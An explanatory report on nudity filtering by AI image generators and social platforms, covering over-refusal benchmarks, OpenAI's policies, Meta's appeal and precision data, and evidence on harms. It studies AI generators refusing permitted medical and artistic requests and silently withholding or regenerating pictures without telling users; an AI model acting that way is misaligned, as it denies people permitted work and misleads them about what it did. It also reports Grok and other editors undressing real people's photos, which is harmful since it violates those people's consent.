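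The models also refused many of the women's health prompts. Every model except Midjourney refused "a breastfeeding baby" before drawing anything. Only DALL-E 3 produced pictures of "a person giving birth", but it made two instead of the usual four, and both were incorrect. No model refused "assassin" or "mafia boss". Most of the prompts asked for "hyperrealistic" pictures, so these results may not apply to a diagram for a leaflet.

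Users could not always tell that a filter had acted. Sometimes the service refused the prompt or said that it had withheld the pictures. With DALL-E 3 through Bing, the user might instead get a black screen, a blurred picture, a request to be more specific, or fewer than four pictures. A user who got two pictures instead of four could easily have mistaken this for a technical fault.

A search engine gives its users more choice than an image generator does. Riccio and colleagues note that Google's image search returned thousands of results for each of their prompts, and that users can switch off its filter for explicit results. They accept that a company creating new pictures has a different responsibility from one that helps people find existing pictures, but they question who decides what is harmful.

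### Checking the finished picture

Qu and colleagues counted 20 concepts in Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Seventeen can trigger a block, and the other three concern children and make the check stricter. The software replaces a blocked picture with a black one, so the user can see that something went wrong but not which concept the picture resembled. A wrongful block also wastes the computing time spent generating the picture, whereas wrongly refusing a prompt wastes very little.

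OpenAI trained its own image classifier for DALL-E 3. At first, the company labelled a training image unsafe if a text filter had flagged the prompt that produced it. But flagged prompts often produced harmless images, so the text filter's mistakes carried over into the classifier's training data.

OpenAI corrected the labels with a Microsoft service that scores how "racy" a picture is, after checking 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a threshold. On one of OpenAI's test sets, this reduced the false positive rate from 16.9% to 9.6%, while recall stayed at about 87%. The correction may have introduced other mistakes, such as the sensitivity to bras that Guardian journalists found in Microsoft's tool.

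Later changes helped the classifier find small offensive areas in otherwise harmless pictures, and left its false positive rate at 10.4%. That rate applies to a test set built for this purpose, and OpenAI did not say how the classifier performed on art or medical pictures. In the same document, OpenAI gave "nudity portrayed in a medical context" as an example of output that broke its policy, so blocking a picture of a breast examination would have been correct under that policy.

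When the classifier flagged a picture, the system could run the prompt again instead of refusing it, and steer the new picture away from whatever the classifier rated as racy. This is sensible when someone asked for a picnic and got a sexualised woman, but someone who wanted an illustration of breastfeeding might get a more covered-up picture and never learn that the system had discarded the first one.

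Developers who build on OpenAI's models sometimes get a better explanation. In 2026, a developer complained in a post titled *API Issue* on the company's forum that the service was rejecting requests that succeeded in ChatGPT. The error message included the stage of the block ("output") and the category ("sexual"), which showed that the system had accepted the prompt but blocked the picture. The developer added that the service can return fewer pictures than requested without giving a reason.

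### OpenAI's rules since 2024

OpenAI has gradually moved away from a general ban on sexual material, though less for images than for text. Joanne Jang of OpenAI said that sexuality or nudity was important in some users' creative work (Michigan Public, May 2024). Tiffany Li, a law professor who has studied deepfakes, replied that the educational and artistic aims were admirable but that allowing such content might do more harm than good.

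OpenAI later revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* (Wilkins) quotes the new wording: "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) described a move from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. Jang argued that companies tend to overlook what people lose when a model refuses too much. Her examples included public figures, hate symbols and requests to change a person's weight, but not nudity.

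For pictures, OpenAI still aimed to prevent "erotic or sexually exploitative imagery", according to the addendum on that generator. This is narrower than the 2023 rule and seems to allow a life drawing or a diagram of a breast examination. AInauten's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI's planned mode for adults would allow erotic conversations but not pornographic pictures, and that OpenAI postponed it again in March 2026.

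Rules written for other purposes can also block permitted nudity. To protect children, OpenAI did not let users edit uploaded photographs of realistic-looking children when it released the 2025 generator. Its classifier labels any photograph that shows both an adult and a child as showing a child, so a charity could not have used the tool to adapt a photograph of a mother breastfeeding her baby.

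OpenAI's more recent documents are less specific about nudity. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* refer to "sexual" content without saying whether that includes a life drawing or a picture of childbirth. If ChatGPT refuses to produce such a picture, the user cannot tell from these documents whether it made a mistake or applied the rule.

### Pressure for stricter filters

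Some competitors imposed far fewer limits. In 2025, The Decoder described Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as having almost no restrictions on image generation. In early 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to make them appear naked or nearly naked. The scandal gave every provider a strong reason to refuse doubtful requests.

A provider can refuse all nudity, which also blocks images for cancer leaflets and life studies, or concentrate on pictures of real people. The second approach is more practical for a generator than for a social network, because the company knows whether the user uploaded a photograph and what change they asked for. OpenAI now analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. But checking uploads is not enough, because OpenAI's generator can draw many public figures from a name alone. A provider taking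 this approach therefore also needs a way to recognise real people in the finished picture.

### Tests of excessive refusal

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of providers. It tested five systems on harmless prompts that look risky. A language model wrote these prompts and removed any that were harmful, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. For each of nine subjects, including sexual content, they tested about 200 harmless prompts and a similar number of harmful ones, with smaller samples for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. The table shows the results for sexual content.

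| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 34% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with the safety checker | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all nine subjects, the systems that were better at avoiding harmful pictures generally refused more harmless prompts, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a fundamental trade-off. For sexual content, though, the developers' version of DALL-E 3 refused almost as many harmful prompts as Imagen 3 but only half as many harmless ones. DALL-E 3 produced pictures for about two thirds of the harmless prompts, and three AI judges, deciding by majority vote, rated none of these pictures harmful. Google could probably have let Imagen 3 accept many more harmless requests without much extra risk, at least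 from straightforward requests like those in the test.

Stable Diffusion's low refusal rate is less impressive because its safety checker caught at most about a fifth of the harmful pictures (16.5 out of 76.8). The checker flagged 16.5% of the pictures made from harmful prompts and passed another 60% or so that the judges considered harmful. It had done much better in Qu and colleagues' test, which used pictures from other sources.

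The refusal rates for harmless prompts are high partly because the researchers looked for difficult cases. They kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused. They also set FLUX1.1 Pro's tolerance to its lowest level, and it might have refused fewer prompts at a more lenient setting. The prompts were about sexual subjects in general, so the results do not include a separate rate for art, medicine or education.

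The team also had a language model reword the harmless prompts, as some providers do automatically. For sexual content, refusal rates fell from 68% to 50.5% for Imagen 3 and from 36.5% to 7% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. However, human reviewers found that only 66% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, so a provider that rewrites prompts would give some users a picture they had not asked for.

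OpenAI reported much lower rates for its 2025 generator. It measured how often the system avoided refusing permitted requests, with 1 as a perfect score. The system scored 0.884 on 364 test conversations about erotic content by human testers and 0.859 on 927 written by software. These scores suggest that it wrongly refused about 12% and 14% of permitted requests, though OpenAI does not say how many of the requests were permitted. The system scored 0.993 on prompts that covered all subjects and were chosen to resemble ordinary use. A system can therefore wrongly refuse very few requests overall and still often refuse people who work on subjects close to the limit of what it permits.

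In the same figures, letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the checks on prompts and pictures, reduced unsafe results in the human-written erotic tests from 2.9% to 2.1%. It also raised wrongful refusals from about 9% to about 12%.

OpenAI's two 2026 documents give no rate of wrongful refusal. OpenAI reports that the larger version of Images 2.5 let through 0.52% of attempts to produce forbidden sexual images, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages would fit a test of 193 prompts in which Images 2.5 let through one image and Images 2.0 let through four, and OpenAI does not consider the difference statistically significant. It has since published another document, for Images 2.6.

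The Images 2.0 document reports that in standard mode, the model produced 685 forbidden pictures of all kinds during testing. The check on finished pictures caught 598 of them, and the check on prompts caught 60 more. OpenAI did not report how many harmless requests the prompt check refuses, so readers cannot judge whether those 60 justify using it.

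## Appeals, corrections and published error rates

A user can reword a prompt that an image generator refuses in seconds, but getting a social network to reverse the removal of a photograph can take months. A Czech photographer of artistic nudes blurred both nipples in a picture, in line with Meta's rules, but Facebook removed it. In December 2025 the photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the European Union. The Centre disagreed with Meta and recommended showing the photograph to adults only, as Meta's standard prescribes for near nudity. Meta restored it in March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

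### Notices and first appeals

People can appeal a decision about their post only if they know about it. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) reports that the company successfully notified users of more than 95% of Instagram removals in early 2025, up from 79% a year earlier, and 90% of Facebook removals, up from 81%. These figures cover all policies and exclude removals for which Meta deliberately sends no notice, such as spam. Even at 95%, users were not successfully notified of up to about 8 million Instagram removals in three months.

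The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many of their decisions users contest. The table uses Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which covers ordinary posts in the EU from January to June 2025.

| Action on Instagram | Posts | Appeals | Reversed after appeal | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal for adult nudity and sexual activity | 1,702,347 | 364,143 | 215,448 | 59% |
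| Removal for hateful conduct | 1,443,511 | 217,371 | 34,975 | 16% |
| Removal under any policy | 14,311,501 | 1,494,708 | 559,393 | 37% |
| Demotion for adult nudity and sexual activity | 1,849,505 | 489 | 258 | 53% |

Nudity accounted for 12% of all removals but 39% of the posts that Meta restored after an appeal. Software made 92% of the nudity removals. Half of all appeals on Facebook and Instagram got a decision within about 54 minutes, but Meta does not say how many of those decisions a person made.

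An appeal may also give the second reviewer no new information. Emma Shapiro, the artist whose account Meta deleted a day after she appealed, had used a one-click process in the app. Her lawyers told Dawson that she had no opportunity to give reasons, context or evidence. That is a serious gap for nudity, because several of Meta's exceptions depend on why someone posted a picture. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision about a user who threatened a journalist, the Oversight Board asked platforms to accept written reasons and prioritize human review in borderline cases.

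### Meta's refusal to guarantee a human reviewer

After its first breast cancer case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to let users appeal every automated nudity removal to a person. Meta declined, saying that reviewers already handle most appeals and will look at an appeal against a nudity removal unless the company is short of capacity.

This exception matters most when mistakes are likely to accumulate, as in 2020, when the pandemic reduced Meta's review staff. Review capacity has recently fallen again. According to Social Media Today, Meta reported about 7,700 moderators for the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report.

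Guaranteeing human review of appeals might not cost very much. Instagram users in the EU filed about 2,000 appeals a day against nudity removals in early 2025. If each took a reviewer five minutes, Meta would need about 21 eight-hour shifts a day. Worldwide, it would need several times as many, plus spare staff for busy periods.

Human reviewers can also make wrong decisions. Meta treats nudity as "language agnostic" and sends it to a worldwide pool of about 4,600 reviewers because, it says, such posts generally contain no language. But the Brazilian breast cancer post included an explanation in Portuguese, and many medical and educational posts rely on a caption. Meta does not say whether these reviewers get a translation.

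### Demotions that nobody appeals

Instagram demoted more posts for nudity in the EU than it removed, and software made all of those decisions. Users appealed about one removal in five but only 489 demotions, or one in 3,800.

Most of them probably never knew their posts had been demoted, because a demoted post looks normal to its author. Meta lets EU users ask for a review of a demotion, but its notification figures cover only removals. Some users may have known but not cared enough to appeal.

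In *Instagram thinks I’m doing meth*, the writer Jo Elvin (2026) says that views of her Instagram Stories fell from at least 10,000 to about 800, and that she first assumed she had become boring. Months after she posted a Story on 30 July, she found out by accident, from Meta's AI help tool, that the company had restricted her account on the grounds that the Story promoted drug use. She could not see the removed Story without first filing an appeal. Someone whose account Meta restricts over a nude painting could be in the same position.

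Meta reversed just over half of the 489 demotions that users contested. This is very weak evidence about the other 1.8 million demotions, because so few people appealed. Meta also points out that a demoted post may not have broken its Community Standards, so a demotion can be correct even if the post would be allowed to stay up.

### What restoration does not repair

A user loses little if Meta corrects a mistake within an hour, but much more if the first appeal fails. Meta restored the fifteen breast cancer posts from late 2024 only after the Oversight Board raised them, and Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision. Feeds favour recent posts, so a photograph restored after two months will probably reach few of the people who would have seen it when it was new, and any exhibition it promoted may have closed.

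When Meta removes a post, it may also add a *strike*, a mark against the account that expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning. With more strikes, an Instagram user can lose the ability to broadcast live, or Instagram may stop recommending the account to others. Eventually Meta disables the account. The Oversight Board complained that Meta does not publish the restrictions it applies on Instagram before it disables an account.

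A wrongful removal can add a strike to an account, so someone who posts many permitted nudes has a reason to appeal every removal, even of unimportant posts. For most violations, Meta adds no strike if the post is more than 90 days old, so its removal of a nine-year-old breast self-examination video would not normally count against the account.

Wrongly disabling a whole account can be the hardest mistake to correct. A 16-year-old in Maryland used Instagram to show her performances with her dogs until Meta disabled her account under its policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. Meta rejected her appeal within 24 hours. CBS News' *Meta finds Baltimore County teen did not violate sexual exploitation policy* reports that Meta restored the account and apologised within hours of a call from a television station. Meta did not answer the station's question about whether people had taken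 part in either decision.

More than 750 people and organisations sent the Board comments on its account case, and many complained that Meta had banned them without explanation or human review. The Board cannot take appeals from users against account bans, so it could decide this case only because Meta referred it.

### Outside review in Europe

EU users can take a dispute to a certified body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which is free for them. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, which only have to engage in good faith. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre examined 229 removals for adult nudity or sexual activity across several platforms and overturned 111 (48%). It also examined 18 complaints about sexual material that platforms had left up, and sided with the person complaining in 11.

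In most other disputes the Centre never saw the material. If a platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 such decisions, 72% of its total. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, sent only the text of the user's profile, or argued that the law did not cover the dispute. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

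The Centre decided for users in 88% of cases when default decisions are included, and in 59% of cases where it could review the material. Only the 59% figure reflects a judgement about the platforms' decisions. Even when users win by default, the result may bring no practical change.

Meta reports that it received 241 decisions about Instagram from outside bodies in the first half of 2025, of which 195 went against it, and that it implemented decisions in 23% of disputes. It does not say how many were default decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that outside bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok over the same six months.

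Shapiro's lawyers have also used this route, through a different body, User Rights, alongside their complaint to the Spanish regulator. Platforms with inadequate appeal systems risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

### Why reversals do not give an error rate

Meta reversed 59% of the nudity removals that Instagram users in the EU appealed, but that does not mean 59% of all nudity removals were wrong. People are more likely to appeal if they think they have a good case. A museum has more reason to appeal than a spammer who posts pornography from a throwaway account.

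The same data give a rough range for the share of Meta's nudity removals that were wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake and Meta made no other mistakes, the share was 12.7%. If removals that were not appealed were wrong as often as those that were, it was 59%. The true share is probably nearer the lower figure, but it could be well above 12.7% because some people with a good case give up or never see a notice.

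Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some appeals and reversals concern removals from before January 2025, and Meta says that not every restored post had been removed by mistake. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) also found that the categories in Instagram's first four reports did not add up to the stated totals, and that some figures did not match the EU's database of individual decisions.

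Meta publishes an *automation overturn rate*, the share of automated removals that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. On Instagram, it ranged from 6.1% for Spanish posts to 22.1% for Danish ones. Meta calls the rate only an approximate guide to accuracy and doesn't publish a separate rate for nudity.

The rate for automated nudity removals was almost certainly higher than 4.1%. People made 138,643 of Instagram's nudity removals in the EU. Even if Meta had reversed all of those, the other 76,805 reversals would have been of automated removals, or 4.9% of the automated total. A more realistic split would put the rate at around 13%, again ignoring reversals of earlier removals.

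### Meta's precision figures

A better way to measure mistakes is to check a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed. Meta does this to estimate precision, the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label each sampled post again under the company's rules. Sometimes two people label a post independently, and a third decides if they disagree. The figure covers most, but not yet all, enforcement on the two platforms.

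Meta's enforcement precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. By the end of the first half of 2026, Meta put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Like any precision figures, these count only enforcement errors.

For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported both that about one removal in ten was a mistake and that it wrongly removed fewer than one post in a thousand. Both can be true because Meta removes so little of what people post. Suppose users publish a million posts and Meta removes 8,000 of them, of which 800 broke no rule. One removal in ten is then wrong, but only 0.08% of all posts are wrongly removed. In general:

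share of all posts wrongly removed = share of posts removed × (1 − precision)

The smaller figure can still represent many mistakes. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or more than half a million a day in total. In the next quarter, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". Meta did not say which policies the bug affected.

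Meta publishes no precision figure for nudity alone. It reports precision only in its *Cross-Policy Data*, which combines all policies. Its page on adult nudity lists prevalence, the amount of content Meta acted on, the share it found before anyone reported it, appeals and restorations. Meta publishes no separate figures for art, breastfeeding or medical images.

The combined figure is a poor guide to precision for nudity because other policies account for most removals. Nudity made up 12% of Instagram's removals in the EU data. If that share held worldwide, an overall precision of 92% could mean a precision for nudity anywhere from 33% (if all the mistakes concerned nudity) to 100% (if none did).

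Meta probably has a more useful number, the precision of its nudity removals alone. *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Meta measures precision separately for each kind of violation, because spam removals would otherwise dominate the result. It then uses the number of removals of each kind to estimate the mistakes and adds them up. Where a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader one, but a shortage seems unlikely for nudity, since Instagram alone removed 1.7 million posts for it in the EU in six months.

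In 2021 the Oversight Board had asked for something similar. It wanted Meta to continually audit a representative sample of automated removals, so that Meta could reverse mistakes and learn from them. Meta said it already did this but, according to the Board, published nothing to demonstrate it. In May 2025 the Board added that Meta had answered this request together with the one on text recognition and had never discussed the proposed audit.

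Meta's precision sampling, which it made public seven months later, does part of this. But the published figures combine automated removals with those made by people, and Meta does not say whether it restores the wrongly removed posts it finds in the sample.

### Labels, blurring and warnings on phones

A platform can reduce the harm from its mistakes, even if it makes just as many, by labelling, blurring or age-restricting doubtful pictures instead of removing them. These measures can also be applied wrongly, and since March 2026 Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about warning screens and demotions.

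Phones can do the blurring instead. Since 2023, iPhones have had an optional setting that blurs pictures the owner receives if software on the phone detects nudity, and the owner can tap to see them. Instagram introduced a similar feature for private messages in 2024. If the software blurs a picture by mistake, the recipient only has to tap it, and the sender gets no strike and has nothing to appeal. This suits people who don't want to see nudity unexpectedly, but it does little for someone whose intimate pictures others are sharing without consent, because anyone who wants to see them still can.

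Platforms could combine blurring with removal by using two thresholds. The table below uses the earlier example of a million images, 5,000 of them forbidden. The first column shows the middle threshold from that example. In the second, the platform removes images above the higher threshold and blurs those between the lower and higher thresholds.

| Result | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
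| Forbidden images removed | 4,750 | 4,000 |
| Forbidden images blurred | 0 | 950 |
| Forbidden images missed | 250 | 50 |
| Permitted images removed | 9,950 | 1,990 |
| Permitted images blurred | 0 | 27,860 |

The second system wrongly removes 7,960 fewer images but blurs 27,860 permitted ones. If all the images would otherwise have had equally large audiences, permitted images keep more of their viewers under the second system only if fewer than about 29% of people decline to look behind the blur. Above that share, permitted images lose more viewers in total under the second system, although the loss is spread across more images.

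Meta's published nudity statistics do not include the share of people who open a labelled picture. The company could measure the label's effect by showing the same permitted pictures with a label to some randomly chosen users and without one to others. It could measure this separately for paintings, breastfeeding photographs and cancer guides.

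## What nudity rules are meant to prevent, and the evidence

A filter's mistakes are easier to accept if the rule behind it prevents serious harm. Platforms restrict nudity for five main reasons: to spare viewers nudity they don't want to see, to protect children from sexual material, to catch non-consensual images, to satisfy advertisers, app stores and payment firms, and to comply with the law. Most of the available evidence shows that a harm exists, but much less shows that a nudity rule reduces it.

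### Viewers who would rather not see nudity

Nudity rules most directly benefit people scrolling through a feed at work or on a train, who are less likely to come across a nude picture unexpectedly. Meta says it restricts nudity partly because some viewers are sensitive to it, but its policy cites no research on how many adults mind unexpected nudity, or how much.

Better figures exist for adolescents. *Exposure to Sexually Explicit Materials and Feelings after Exposure among Adolescents* (Lebedíková, Mýlek and colleagues, 2022) draws on a school survey of 11- to 16-year-olds in nine European countries. Of the 8,820 who answered, 48% had seen sexual images in the past year, online or elsewhere. Among those who described their feelings about the last time, 31% said they had been at least a little upset, 40% neither happy nor upset, and 29% happy. Girls were more likely than boys to have been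 upset (46% compared with 18%).

The survey covered "obviously sexual" images, so it is not evidence about paintings or medical photographs. It also did not separate adolescents who looked for the images from those who came across them by accident. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions*, a study of ways to keep pornography from adolescents, notes that accidental viewing may do more harm because it comes as a shock.

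If the shock is the problem, this purpose supports blurring and warning labels better than it supports removal.

### Children and pornography

In a 2025 survey by the Children's Commissioner for England, 59% of respondents said they had seen pornography online by accident, up from 38% in 2023. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, notes that the survey covered 1,020 people aged 16 to 21, so many were recalling events from years earlier. The Commissioner had also claimed in interviews that half of 11-year-olds had seen the most "heinous" pornography, but Full Fact found that this was untrue, as far as it could tell.

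Of the respondents who had seen pornography, 45% had seen it on X, 23% on Instagram and 22% on TikTok, according to Computer Weekly. X allows pornography and the other two ban it, so one would expect this pattern if bans work. But the figures do not account for how many children use each platform, and those who want pornography have a reason to choose X. The figures also show that a good deal of pornography gets past the bans.

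Surveys like this cannot show what children would have seen without the rule. The closest tests concern filters that parents use at home. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Przybylski and Nash first analysed a 2010 survey of 13,176 European families. In the previous year, 17% of adolescents without a home filter had seen images of someone naked, compared with 12% of those with one. At that rate, 17 households would have to use a filter to prevent one adolescent from seeing such images. For violent pornography, 77 households would have to use one.

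Even these modest effects may be overstated, because the comparison did not adjust for age. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds were nearly five times as likely as 11-year-olds to have seen sexual images. If all six ages were equally common in the survey, age alone would account for about three points of the seven-percentage-point gap between families with and without filters.

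Przybylski and Nash then surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15, having registered their analysis plan in advance. About 39% had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their families used a filter. Seeing violent pornography was more common in homes with filters (14% against 7%), perhaps because some parents had installed filters after discovering a problem.

Studies of adults also suggest that people who want pornography usually find it. Since 2023, 25 American states have required pornographic sites to check ages, and Pornhub, the largest, has blocked users in nearly all of those states rather than check their ages. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (2026), Brown, Davis and Pope tracked browsing by a large panel of adults. Of every 100 hours these adults had spent on the leading pornographic sites before the laws took effect, only about 10 disappeared.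 About 50 were already on sites that went on to ignore the laws, 30 continued through software that disguises a user's location, and 10 moved to sites that had not complied.

A child who isn't looking for pornography is unlikely to install software to get around a block, so a block may work better against accidental exposure than against deliberate viewing. In a British survey of 16- and 17-year-olds, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), more had seen pornography on social media (63%) than on pornographic sites (47%), but they viewed it much more often on the sites. A social network's nudity rule could therefore spare many children accidental exposure without much reducing the amount of pornography that teenagers watch.

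### The argument from unobservable consent

The best argument for a broad ban, implied by Meta's default, is that a nude photograph rarely shows whether the person in it consented or is over 18, so removing every nude also removes the images of victims.

Leaving up a victim's nude picture is a more serious mistake than removing a permitted one. A photographer whose work is removed can appeal or show it elsewhere, but a woman whose former partner has posted her picture may never regain control of it, because strangers can save it and post it again. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* covers a British service for adults in this position, which recorded 225 reports of worsening mental health conditions, 50 of suicidal thoughts and 36 of disruption at work that year. These counts depend on what callers chose to mention, but they show that the harm can be severe.

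A ban on nudity also makes complaints simpler. A victim who finds her photograph on Instagram only has to point out that it is a nude. On X, which permits consensual nudity, she may have to persuade the company that she did not consent.

Finally, a list of forbidden body parts is cheap to enforce. Matt Mullenweg, whose company Automattic owns the blogging network Tumblr, estimated in 2022 that an adult social network would need at least $7 million a year for every million daily users (Griffin, 2022, *Tumblr boss says the internet has fundamentally changed its stance on pornography*). This rough figure included storage and bandwidth as well as moderation. It was also for a network that welcomes pornography, so allowing nude portraits might cost much less.

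Parts of this argument are weaker than they look. A ban is predictable only if it has few exceptions, and Meta's has so many that it is unclear whether Erin O'Connor's pregnancy portraits broke it. Dropping the exceptions would make the rule clearer but also block breast cancer guides. A platform also doesn't need a general ban to make complaints simple, since it could remove any nude as soon as the person in it objects. But only a general ban can remove harmful pictures that nobody has reported.

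### Fingerprints that victims supply

The main alternative is to let victims identify the pictures. StopNCII.org, a service from SWGfL, which runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, lets people hash their own intimate images so that participating platforms can block copies without anyone there seeing the picture. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that the number of images had almost doubled in a year and that the service had supported more than 785,000 cases. It does not give the number of uploads the hashes had matched, so these figures don't show how much sharing the service prevented.

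Once victims come forward, their images usually get taken down. The helpline reported 20,841 images on behalf of people who contacted it in 2025, and 4,165 more from older cases. Platforms and websites have removed over 94% of them.

But people cannot fingerprint a picture they do not know about. Among women who contacted the helpline, 7% said someone had made intimate images of them without their knowledge or consent. Mortimer thinks the true share is much higher, because callers tend to mention this only in passing. The helpline received only 63 reports of synthetic sexual images being shared, and she explains that the people shown in them often do not know the images exist.

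Nudity bans have gaps too. In the helpline's records of where images had appeared, general pornography sites made up 26.8%, private channels such as email and direct messages 19.6%, public Instagram 8.4% and public Facebook 6.5%. Meta's ban therefore covers only a small part of the problem as victims see it, though that part may be small partly because images Meta blocks at upload never reach the helpline's records. Another 39 reports concerned images that were intimate in the victim's culture but not under British law, such as a photograph of a woman without her usual hijab.

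| Harmful image | General nudity ban | Victim's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Nude that the victim has a copy of | Catches it if the classifier does | Catches copies on participating platforms |
| Nude taken with a hidden camera | Can catch it | Misses it until the victim finds out |
| Newly faked nude | Can catch it | Misses it until the victim finds out |
| Photograph without a hijab | Misses it | Could catch it, if the service accepts such pictures |
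| Nude on a pornographic site | Does not apply | Catches it only if the site participates |

We don't know how many images fall into the second and third rows, because Meta does not publish the share of removed nudes that were non-consensual. Instagram removed 1.7 million posts for nudity in the EU in the first half of 2025. If one in 1,000 of those was non-consensual, and victims had already fingerprinted a tenth of the non-consensual ones, the ban would have caught about 1,530 images that fingerprints would have missed. If the share was one in 100, it would have caught about 15,300. Both shares are invented, and the case for the ban depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

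Meta could find out more by keeping hashes of the nudes it removes and comparing them with the hashes that victims submit later. Each match would be a picture that Meta had removed under the ban before the victim acted. The count of matches would still leave out victims who never learn of the picture.

Similar tools exist for children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, added 317,101 images and videos to its list of hashes of child sexual abuse material in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Under-18s can report pictures of themselves through a service called Report Remove, which received 1,894 reports in 2025. Analysts confirmed abuse imagery in 1,175 of them, according to the foundation's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026). However, a new picture has no hash, and a 17-year-old can look like an adult. A general ban on nudity can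 block such pictures when a list of known images cannot.

### Requests to a decoy image editor

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) provides some of the best evidence of demand for faked nudes. For the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up decoy image editors on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and small applications. The decoys, which did not advertise any sexual use, recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture.

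In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. It classed 73% as sexual, and 83% of those, or about three in five of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of the people targeted. About 53 requests, or 6.7% of the sexual ones, concerned a minor.

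Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not present the editors as sexual tools. But the figure is probably too high for image editors in general. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* points out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT have safeguards against those requests, so people who want such images have a reason to look elsewhere. The researchers recorded no account details, so some of the requests may have come from the same user rewording after seeing the error message. It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Even so, hundreds of attempts in a week are strong evidence that many people want to make these images.

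The experiment did not test whether a filter would have stopped them. In a separate audit, the researchers found that only 3% of the popular applications they examined checked finished pictures, and none checked requests. Seven of nine leading editing models complied with a plain request to make a person topless. A nudity filter would probably block many such results, though users could move to another application. A narrower rule against undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph would probably block many of them too, and would still let people generate a life drawing or a diagram of a breast.

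### Paintings and cancer diagrams

The argument from consent applies only when an image shows a real person who may not have consented to it. A labelled drawing of a breast with a lump usually shows no particular person, and removing a Modigliani nude does not remove anyone's stolen photograph. A ban meant to catch non-consensual images should not cover either one.

An exemption for anything that looks painted would be easy to exploit, because someone could use an image generator to turn a former partner's photograph into a nude "oil painting" with a recognisable face. A platform could instead exempt known works in museum collections and anatomical drawings that identify no one. Photographs of cancer symptoms show real people, but a charity can keep their written consent and produce it if a moderator asks.

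Exemptions may also let more pornography through, since software can mistake it for art, as Riccio and colleagues' best method sometimes did.

### App stores, payment firms and Tumblr's 2018 ban

A ban can also protect the platform itself, which benefits users if the ban keeps the service running. In November 2018, Apple suspended Tumblr from its App Store over child sexual abuse images. Within weeks Tumblr, then owned by Verizon, announced a ban on almost all adult content, to be enforced largely by software.

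Mullenweg later said that apps supplied 85% of Tumblr's page views, and that a permanent App Store ban would probably have forced it to close. But according to Pluralistic's *Porn on Tumblr is a complicated subject* (2022), Twitter and Reddit kept both their adult content and their place in the app stores, and Mullenweg guessed that they were too big to block. *Vertical Governance of Online Speech* (McRae, 2025) gives causal evidence that an app store's rules can change what people post on smaller networks, but the rules in that study concerned violent threats and misinformation.

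The evidence on advertisers is thinner. When Tumblr announced the ban, the New Statesman wrote that it was unclear whether pornography had been driving advertising money away. Susanna Paasonen, who studies sexual content on platforms, told The Spectator in *Can social media be sex-positive?* that brands do not want to appear beside explicit sex. Her claim is plausible, but it does not justify removing a museum's paintings.

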